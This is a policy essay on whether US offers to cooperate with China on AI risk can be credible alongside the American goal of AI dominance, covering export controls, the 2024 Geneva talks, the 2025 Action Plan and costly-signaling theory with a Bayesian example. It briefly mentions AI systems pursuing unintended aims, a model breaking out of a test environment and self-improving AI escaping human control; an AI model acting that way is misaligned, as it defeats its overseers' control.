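# Reconciling AI Risk-Reduction Offers to China with the US Goal of AI Dominance

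## The American goal, the offers to China and why they pull against each other

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a contest. The AI Action Plan, a strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025, calls for American global dominance in AI. The same administration has offered China talks on the dangers of advanced AI, and China has accepted. The administration is therefore asking for help with safety from the country it means to beat, and Chinese officials may have reason to doubt its motives.

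US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken publicly for both winning the AI race and cooperating with China. In early September 2026 he said that if China won the race "there is no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). Less than three weeks later the White House announced a standing dialogue with China on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November Bessent was telling a New York audience that the two countries had to show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

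President Trump has been less enthusiastic. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a warning line for AI incidents, but said around the same time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen in November he spoke against global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

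### The terms of the dispute

A risk-reduction offer is a proposal by one government to another for steps that lower a danger to both. One example is the warning line, which the White House described as a channel for "SI incidents". SI is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name since 2026 for what others call AI. The Chinese State Council's version of the same sentence has "AI incidents" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

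Catastrophic risks are dangers of mass harm. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, gives several in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). They include a terrorist group using AI to make a new biological weapon that doctors can neither detect nor treat, and a powerful AI system pursuing aims its makers never intended.

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send certain goods to named countries or users. Since October 2022, for example, companies have needed a licence to ship equipment to Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, and American officials refuse these licences by default.

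Containment is a policy of holding back a rival's growth in power. In this dispute, the term is mostly a Chinese accusation. In March 2023, Xi told delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", as Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2023) reported, citing Chinese state media.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a carve-out, which is an agreement to treat a named set of risks separately from the wider competition. The talks would cover cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. They would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure over open-source models.

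### Why the two aims conflict, and why they may not

A safety rule rarely affects the leading country and the one behind it equally. If both governments agreed to stop training models above some level of ability until testing improved, the leader would keep its lead for as long as the rule lasted. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the talks to produce safety agreements that would probably put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. An official in Beijing could understandably see the two proposals as a single plan to keep China behind.

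If the US proposed limits on open-source models, it would be hard to tell whether the proposal was sincere or self-serving. Anyone can download such a model and alter it, so the developer's safeguards may not survive. This is an unsolved safety problem. But almost all of China's models are open source, because Chinese firms have used free distribution to spread them at home and abroad. A limit on open release would therefore fall mostly on China, however good the reasons for it. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Chinese officials would see American pressure for a limit as a backdoor way to hold back their industry, and they advise against such pressure.

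American officials fear the opposite, that caution would let China catch up. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anyone who ranks the risks that way will see a delay for extra testing as a danger in itself, unless China delays too and its delay can be checked. Checking is difficult because, as Sullivan points out, inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything a given algorithm can do.

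Safety talks can also reveal capabilities. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A government that explains how it tests models for hacking skill reveals something about how good it thinks they have become, and possibly about where its own defences are weak.

The case that revived interest in the talks shows the difficulty. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Chinese banks and power companies presumably run software with similar flaws, and access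 would have helped them fix it, but it would also have given a rival a first-rate hacking tool. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington. The same AI model can speed up research and help to cause terrible harm, whereas with nuclear technology, Sullivan writes, there is a fairly clear line between a power station and a bomb.

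Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run leading models. China needs these chips to catch up, but the United States withholds them. The US government therefore offers China cooperation while refusing licences for chips, sometimes within days of each other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship just after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen.

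A government that wants to win the AI race can still want to prevent accidents. An engineered disease or an AI system that had escaped human control would also endanger the country with the better models. Sullivan goes further and argues that the intensity of the rivalry makes diplomacy necessary, because two militaries that use AI to make decisions faster are more likely to go to war by accident. McGuire strongly supports export controls, but he thinks tightening them would not rule out cooperation on safety, and he wants to keep the controls out of the talks.

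MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each government would tell the other how it finds and reduces a danger, then do what it thought wise for its own reasons. Neither would make its precautions conditional on a concession, so there would be no bargain for the other side to exploit.

This seems right for precautions that a country would take even if it had no rival. It is less convincing where the danger comes from the race. If companies cut their testing short because they fear losing ground, the remedy is to slow down, but each government then has a reason to wait for the other to go first, and parallel action does not solve that problem. The United States and China also disagree about matters that have little to do with who is ahead. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial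 Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American laboratory Sandia, lists the role of the United Nations and the values that AI rules should reflect as points of disagreement.

### The record before 2025

The tension is older than the Action Plan. American export controls had long aimed to keep the country a couple of generations ahead of competitors. In a September 2022 speech on technology policy, Sullivan dropped that approach and said that for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also cited the controls that the United States and its allies had just placed on Russia as evidence that such measures could wear down an adversary over time.

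Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued two export control rules aimed at China. They restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. They also covered some goods made outside the United States, and required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau justified the rules on the grounds that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. But an assistant secretary, in the same release, also cited China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and spoke of American "technological leadership".

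At a public briefing on 13 October, officials from the bureau explained the new approach with Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Covington, another American law firm, told its clients in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) that the rules reflected a new approach to "technology containment".

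So the Chinese reading had some American support. The day after the rules came out, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that the United States was acting to keep its "sci-tech hegemony", The Independent reported. A week later, according to a ministry transcript, she accused it of stretching the idea of national security to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". Xi's speech on containment followed within five months. The American documents contain both motives for the controls, holding back China's army and holding back its growth. They also present the denial of chips as protection against danger, which gives Chinese officials a reason to be wary when Americans talk to them about risk.

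Biden and Xi agreed to hold expert talks on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Before the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, an American official said they would exchange views on technical risks but did not aim for particular results or plan to issue a joint statement (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*).

The two governments published separate accounts the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and added that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account was similarly courteous but protested against American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*.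 Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says it identified areas of risk that needed more work. The two governments did not restart the talks until 2026.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That is probably part of the reason, but the White House's list of participants is less lopsided. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator took part alongside its diplomats, and the American team included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. A Chinese delegation with a grievance about those controls would have had good reason to raise it with the Commerce Department present, whoever else attended.

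The one agreement of the period concerned nuclear weapons. In 2023 Sullivan announced that the United States would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise a nuclear launch without a human in the decision (Deccan Herald, *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). The United States had already made that promise for itself in 2022, but China's military had not, the analyst Paul Scharre told Keaten (2024) in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which explains why no such deal came out of Woodside, observed that the United States would thus have given up nothing by making the promise jointly. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI by then, and even a non-binding statement was ambitious.

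Biden and Xi made the statement a year later, in Lima in November 2024, saying that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters the same day that he worried about two nuclear powers, both strong in AI, being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand a nuclear arsenal to a machine. Xi complained about the chip controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them, but the two still made the statement. Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it forward.

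Sullivan has since written that the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American risk-reduction proposals, and that agreeing would put China visibly at odds with Russia, a partner that had opposed similar language in international bodies. This is one negotiator's account, and at the time he declined to explain why Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan takes the result as proof that the two countries can manage risk while they compete. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it less significant because they think each government already saw the restraint as sensible, and the diplomats were negotiating only over when and where to say so. If they are right, the two sides spent more than a year on a promise that required neither to change its plans, and a promise that did would presumably be much harder to get.

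As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue and an agreed incident channel (the warning line of September). Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that they also have an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The chip controls remain, and Trump and Xi have yet to hold their planned meeting at the G20 summit in Miami. This raises the questions of whether a government that has declared its intention to win can send its rival a credible signal of good faith, and whether the two sides can keep catastrophic risks separate from the competition.

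## What the goal of AI dominance commits Washington to

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*. The order makes it official policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance for the sake of security, competitiveness and "human flourishing". It defines artificial intelligence but does not define dominance.

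It also told officials to write a plan, which the White House published that July as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the foreword, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this goal requires that China stop being a serious competitor, since the US could lead and still be challenged by a close rival.

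Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, then his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also acting national security adviser. They write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means everything from chips and data centres to models and the businesses that use them. The officials offer no argument for the claim, though much of the plan depends on it.

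### What the plan would do abroad

Two of the plan's three pillars concern the American economy, and call for fewer regulations and for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply. The third covers diplomacy and security. The Commerce Department would help companies export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. American diplomats would work against Chinese influence in the United Nations, the G20 and the bodies that set technical standards. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

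The third pillar also tightens export controls. Officials would explore using location checks on advanced chips to find out whether any had reached a forbidden country. They would also add controls on components of chipmaking machines and use tariffs against allies who undercut the American rules. The plan justifies denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". A Chinese official could quote that phrase as evidence that the controls are partly about competition.

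The third pillar ends with catastrophic risks. The White House warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would test models for these dangers together with the companies that make them. Because America leads in AI, its adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers as those found in American ones.

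On biosecurity, the plan would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The suppliers would also share data on suspicious buyers. The government would work with "allies and partners" to spread such screening abroad. A terrorist could still order from a supplier in a country outside that group, and an engineered disease would spread beyond it.

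So the US government's own strategy already covered most of the risks that MacCarthy and Schonander want to discuss with China a year before the talks. But the strategy's third pillar doesn't propose discussing them with China, and its safety measures are also meant to help the US compete. CAISI's tests are meant to cover the abilities of Chinese systems and the state of international competition. The plan funds research into why models behave as they do and how to control them, partly so that the armed forces can make fuller use of AI. This research is the closest the plan comes to addressing the danger of humans losing control of AI.

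Later official texts have kept the goal. In June 2026 the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page still described a race for global dominance and included a promise that the nation "will win". A later order, from the White House's *US executive orders* list, opens with the claim that AI leadership will promote American "dominance across many domains". *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that Trump has since renamed the technology but told the United Nations in September that he would ensure the United States wins "superintelligence".

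### Four meanings of dominance

American officials use "dominance" to mean at least four things: having the most capable models, having the largest share of world markets and standards, military superiority, and denying China the means to compete. A risk-reduction offer can be harmless to one of these goals and incompatible with another.

The plan's first pillar begins by saying that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. Warning China about incidents would not affect this aim. If an American company told Beijing that one of its models had broken out of a test environment, the disclosure would not weaken the American model or strengthen Chinese ones. Exchanging testing methods conflicts with the aim somewhat, because the methods can reveal capabilities. A joint limit on model capabilities would contradict it. Such a limit would "sustain" dominance by preserving the American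 lead, but the executive order also says to "enhance" it, and the plan tells American companies to innovate faster than their competitors.

**Markets and standards.** In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre quote David Sacks's definition, under which America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. A warning line between the two governments would not affect that goal. Shared safety rules would be harder to reconcile with it, because writing the rules is part of the goal. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then take them to the world, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Rules written jointly with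 China would no longer reflect only American values.

China is competing for the same customers. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A joint safety standard would therefore give some American approval to rules that China could promote through its own organisation.

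**Military superiority.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems, arguing that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes both remarks. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not affect military superiority if neither side planned to do otherwise, but a ban on using AI to find and exploit software flaws would conflict with that goal. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that such tools are valuable to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to give them up.

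Both governments can more easily agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, since each would keep its own weapons. The protocol that Bessent announced in May dealt with this.

Denying China the means to compete succeeds only if China is worse off, whereas the United States could have the best models, the most customers and the strongest army while China also made rapid progress. Some safety help would contradict the goal of denial. Access to Mythos, for instance, would give China a capability that the controls are meant to withhold. Warnings about incidents are compatible with denial because they give China no such capability, but Chinese officials may find it hard to trust warnings from a government that is trying to hold their industry back.

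The four aims also conflict with one another. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl, in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), thinks the decision reflected a belief that such sales would earn money and strengthen American standards without endangering the American lead. The administration had accepted weaker denial of chips to China in exchange for more market share. Seven months earlier, David Sacks had cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

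Washington already gives up some of one kind of AI dominance to gain more of another, so it could also give up a little dominance for safety. The official goal does not rule this out, because nobody has said which kind of dominance matters most.

### How far the race rhetoric binds policy

The goal binds Washington only loosely in law. An executive order directs federal agencies, but a president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. The Action Plan has even less legal force, since its signatories describe its contents as policy recommendations, which agencies would have to carry out under powers they already hold. Neither document forbids talks with China.

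The speeches are much less flexible. Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a White House statement (2025). Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Bessent told an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI.

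Much of this talk is aimed at other Americans. The same article says Trump's warnings about China are directed largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down. Arbel and Tokson give several examples from Congress and the industry. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden companies with European-style rules. Lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Democrats use the theme too. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind "everywhere". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

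Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 is harder to attribute to domestic politics, because he was speaking to foreign governments. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared people who fear the technology to those who had warned about global warming (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked AI companies to slow down. Trump replied on social media that the threat to human existence was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

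Two days after the UN speech, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added that the Department of Justice was the American guardrail. The same day, Bessent disclosed the American proposal for the incident warning line. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy do not fully match.

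Risk-reduction offers to China may fit the goal of AI dominance better than they seem to. Trump rejected control by international bodies in a speech, which fits the Action Plan's complaints about the UN, but a warning line has no inspectors and gives nobody authority over American companies. In the same speech, he promised that America would lead "safely and responsibly", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). China joined the United States in declining to support a call by more than 20 mostly European countries for binding safety measures. A private arrangement between the two governments does not need the outside supervisor that neither wants.

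Calling AI's threat to human existence a "hoax" does more damage. A president who says this can still offer to cooperate against hackers and terrorists, because he has not denied that they are dangerous. But an American proposal to prevent a loss of control of AI would be hard to take seriously if Trump had just said that the danger was invented.

Once officials have called victory non-negotiable, any limit on American companies looks like a retreat, and opponents can quote the officials' words against them. Even speeches meant for voters also have effects abroad. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can help create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, which leaves both less secure. The rhetoric seems to have left room for warnings and consultations, but it would make a joint limit on development very difficult to defend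 at home.

### Bessent's argument from the American lead

Bessent has argued that the talks depend on the US staying ahead. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, he said the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because "we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to talk because America was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead", as Seth reported.

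In May, Bessent was mainly explaining why America could safely talk to China. His argument is reasonable up to a point, since a country with a comfortable lead has less to fear from sharing a warning or a testing method. It also helps him persuade people at home who might see the talks as weakness.

In June he was explaining why China wanted to talk, and that explanation has some merit too. American companies tend to encounter new dangers first because their models are more advanced, so they have information that China needs. The timing is consistent with this, since the two governments agreed to hold talks in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

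But the United States was also ahead during the Geneva meeting in May 2024, and the talks still lapsed for two years. Its lead was evidently not enough to keep China talking. The models of 2026 are far more dangerous than those of 2024, and this probably explains more of the change than the American lead does.

Fear of those models seems to have influenced Bessent too. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that threats to American payment systems helped start his worries about AI. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. Lawder reported that by May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. A payments failure would hurt the United States even if its models were the best in the world, so Washington has a reason to talk that is unrelated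 to dominance and that Beijing shares.

Bessent's own argument is much less attractive to Beijing because it presents the talks as a product of American dominance. If China talks because it is behind, attending is an admission of weakness. The Chinese news site Guancha reported his June remarks under a headline accusing him of talking wild nonsense (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026).

Bessent's conclusion, that America must keep its lead because the lead brought China to the talks, is a bigger problem than the insult. By that logic, every successful meeting is a reason to keep holding China back, and a Chinese official who makes the talks work is helping to justify the chip controls. His reasoning also gives China a reason to wait, because if the side in front gets to bring its own "best practices" to the talks, China would do better to catch up before negotiating.

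In Washington, the argument may be a good way to defend the talks, but it gives Beijing no reason to believe that they serve China's interests. Bessent would do better to say that both countries run their banks on software that AI can now break into.

### Leading a race and winning one

When Bessent talks about staying ahead, he implies that the contest will continue. The Action Plan treats the contest as one that can end, and its signatories compare it to the space race, which America won. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks this difference explains a good deal about each administration's policy.

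Werbach argues that the Biden administration saw AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win. Since the race had no clear end, it made sense to keep whatever advantage the US could while working on dangers both countries faced. He thinks China's government sees AI similarly, since Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" rather than to win outright. But the Trump administration believes the race can and should be won, so it cares less about bias, privacy or misinformation unless they affect the result. It still cares about catastrophic dangers because they could undermine national security.

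Werbach also finds that believing it will win can make a government more relaxed about trade with its rival. If the winner's technology will eventually run everywhere, the separation between the American and Chinese industries is only temporary, and it makes sense to get Chinese companies using American chips now. He predicted in November 2025 that safety in the most advanced models would remain a subject for cooperation, and the 2026 talks have proved him right.

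His distinction affects how long an agreement can be expected to last. Two countries that expect to compete indefinitely will need each other's cooperation for as long as the dangers exist, but a country that expects to win may see no need to keep its promises once it has won, and its rival has to take this into account. We can't predict from the distinction how harsh a policy will be. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead and the chip controls of 2022 both came from the Biden administration.

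Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, doubts that anyone can win the AI race, because he sees it as several contests in which an edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others. American firms make the best models and control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, against about ten percent for Chinese firms. But for many everyday uses the best Chinese models were already almost as good in January 2026, and China could pull ahead in spreading cheaper technology around the world and putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas. The United States would then have to accept a long competition with China and work with it on shared risks.

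In their earlier article, Kahl and Mitre identified five races. Four are for better models, military use, economic use and the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both countries cut corners on safety, and the aim is to avoid it. They recommended strict chip controls alongside narrow cooperation with China, beginning with sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practice. The Trump administration proposed something very similar in September 2026.

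Law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win a military race would be to conquer the other country or otherwise disable it permanently, which they assume few people mean by winning. They accept that a lead is worth having, and that leads in some technologies, such as the machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades.

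Defenders of the race framing can answer that winning does not require a finish line. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, argues that AI can be used throughout an economy and a military, so the country whose technology the world adopts will have a broad foundation for power. It wants America to win on price and quantity as well as performance. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the competition hardly matters, but it gives up the idea of a final victory. Competition for customers can go on for decades, and the competitors can still agree on safety, much as rival airlines can share information about accidents.

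A better argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI might improve itself. If one country built a system that could design a better successor, which then designed a better one still, a small lead might grow until no other country could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because research usually brings diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still be scarce, but they do not rule it out. By September 2026 the possibility was a mainstream concern. Xinhua reported that several leaders of American AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown, partly because of the prospect of self-improvement.

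Those company leaders fear that people could lose control of such a system. If they are right, the technology most likely to decide the race is also among the most dangerous, and the United States would have to give up its best chance of winning in order to limit it. It would give up far less by offering to share warnings or to keep models away from terrorists.

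## When an offer from a rival seeking dominance can be believed

Washington gives up little by offering to share warnings. A government that only wanted to slow China down could make the same offer just as easily, so Chinese officials can infer very little about American motives from the offer alone.

Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), a government can send signals "on the cheap", whatever it intends, whereas indices are too costly to fake or too basic to the country's make-up. A speech about peaceful intentions is a signal. A navy without landing ships is an index, because a country that planned to invade its neighbours by sea would have built some. Most scholars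 now speak of cheap talk and costly signals instead, and use "signal" for both.

### How a signal becomes costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they commit themselves in public, so that voters will punish them for going back on their word. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover the money whatever happens next. In Fearon's model nobody bluffs with either method, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He notes that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to work in every real case.

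The idea of tying hands is older than Fearon's model. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to work out how the United States could credibly threaten war over distant interests (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

A risk-reduction offer contains a promise, and voters may think a leader who breaks a promise to a rival looks tough, whereas one who backs down from a threat of war looks weak. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) cites experiments in which leaders were punished less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or not punished at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) mentions a survey experiment that suggests the opposite, so the question is open. Still, few American voters seem likely to punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing about AI.

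In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more kinds of cost. The sender bears installment costs later, whatever it does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. It bears reducible costs immediately but can recover some of them by keeping its word. For example, a country that builds bomb shelters to signal that it is ready to fight will lose fewer people if it does fight. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a sender more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high. Patell and Guest propose a reducible cost for AI, in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, but they concede that this is far outside normal policy.

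Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A government could tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or sink costs by building test facilities. It could take on installment costs by tracking for years how data centres use their AI chips. Investing in models that people can interpret would be a reducible cost, because it would also improve understanding of the technology.

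Some of these offers would impress Beijing more than others. Yoder explains that a credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender, though it need not hurt an honest one. Test facilities and research on interpretable models are weak signals by that standard, because the Action Plan already calls for both, partly to help the United States compete, and a government bent on holding China back would fund them too. Such a government would be much less willing to let Chinese experts check an account of the chips in American data centres, because that would reveal roughly how much computing power the United States had.

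The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) is that trustworthy countries can reassure each other despite mutual mistrust if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A government that wants fewer AI accidents gains a great deal from China's cooperation, so it should be willing to accept some risk to get it. A government that is only pretending will prefer offers that risk nothing. The size of the risk that Washington accepts is therefore evidence of what it wants. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

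But sending such signals often hurts honest governments too. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is good evidence of friendly intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile government would also sign one that favoured itself. An American proposal to freeze AI capabilities at today's level would fail this test, since it would preserve the American lead. A proposal that bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones would pass, but even a sincere administration might refuse to make it, because it would leave the country more exposed to China and to everyone else. If honest governments therefore send only weak signals, dishonest governments can copy them.

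Washington could make its offers more believable without giving up its lead. It could tell Beijing promptly about an accident at an American laboratory, which would be embarrassing, or share testing methods that reveal something about American capabilities. A government using safety only as a pretext would have little reason to do either.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that an American offer is sincere, meaning that Washington wants to reduce a danger to both countries, and an 80 percent chance that the offer is meant to slow China. Out of 1,000 American governments that look the same from Beijing, 200 would be sincere and 800 would not.

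A government gives up nothing by proposing cooperation in a speech. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 governments are sincere, and that 90 percent of the sincere ones and 80 percent of the insincere ones would make such an offer. Of the resulting 820 offers, 180 would be sincere, so receiving one would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of sincerity from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

Now suppose Washington instead makes an offer that requires a sacrifice, which 60 percent of sincere governments would make but only 10 percent of insincere ones would. In the same week, it also announces new chip curbs, which 70 percent of sincere governments and 90 percent of insincere ones would impose.

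| What Beijing sees | Sincere governments | Insincere governments | Chance that the offer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A free offer | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| A costly offer | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| A costly offer and new chip curbs | 84 | 72 | 54% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If *p* is Beijing's starting belief, *s* the share of sincere governments that would do what Beijing has just seen, and *i* the share of insincere ones, the new belief is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*). The last row also assumes that making a costly offer does not change how likely a government of either type is to impose curbs.

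An offer's credibility depends on the ratio of *s* to *i*, and a sacrifice that deters sincere and insincere governments alike does little to raise that ratio. If an offer were so painful that only 15 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of insincere ones would make it, it would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is sincere from 20 percent to just 27. The absence of an offer that requires sacrifice is also evidence. If Beijing knows that 60 percent of sincere governments and 10 percent of insincere ones would make one, and Washington has not, its estimate falls from 20 percent to 10.

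### Why chip curbs need not ruin an offer

The costly offer raised Beijing's confidence in US sincerity by 40 points, and the chip curbs lowered it by only six. The curbs did little damage because sincere and insincere governments both want to win the race. A sincere government wants to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic but also wants the best chips for itself, so it will usually restrict chip sales. Beijing already knew that the United States was competing, so the curbs gave it little new evidence about sincerity.

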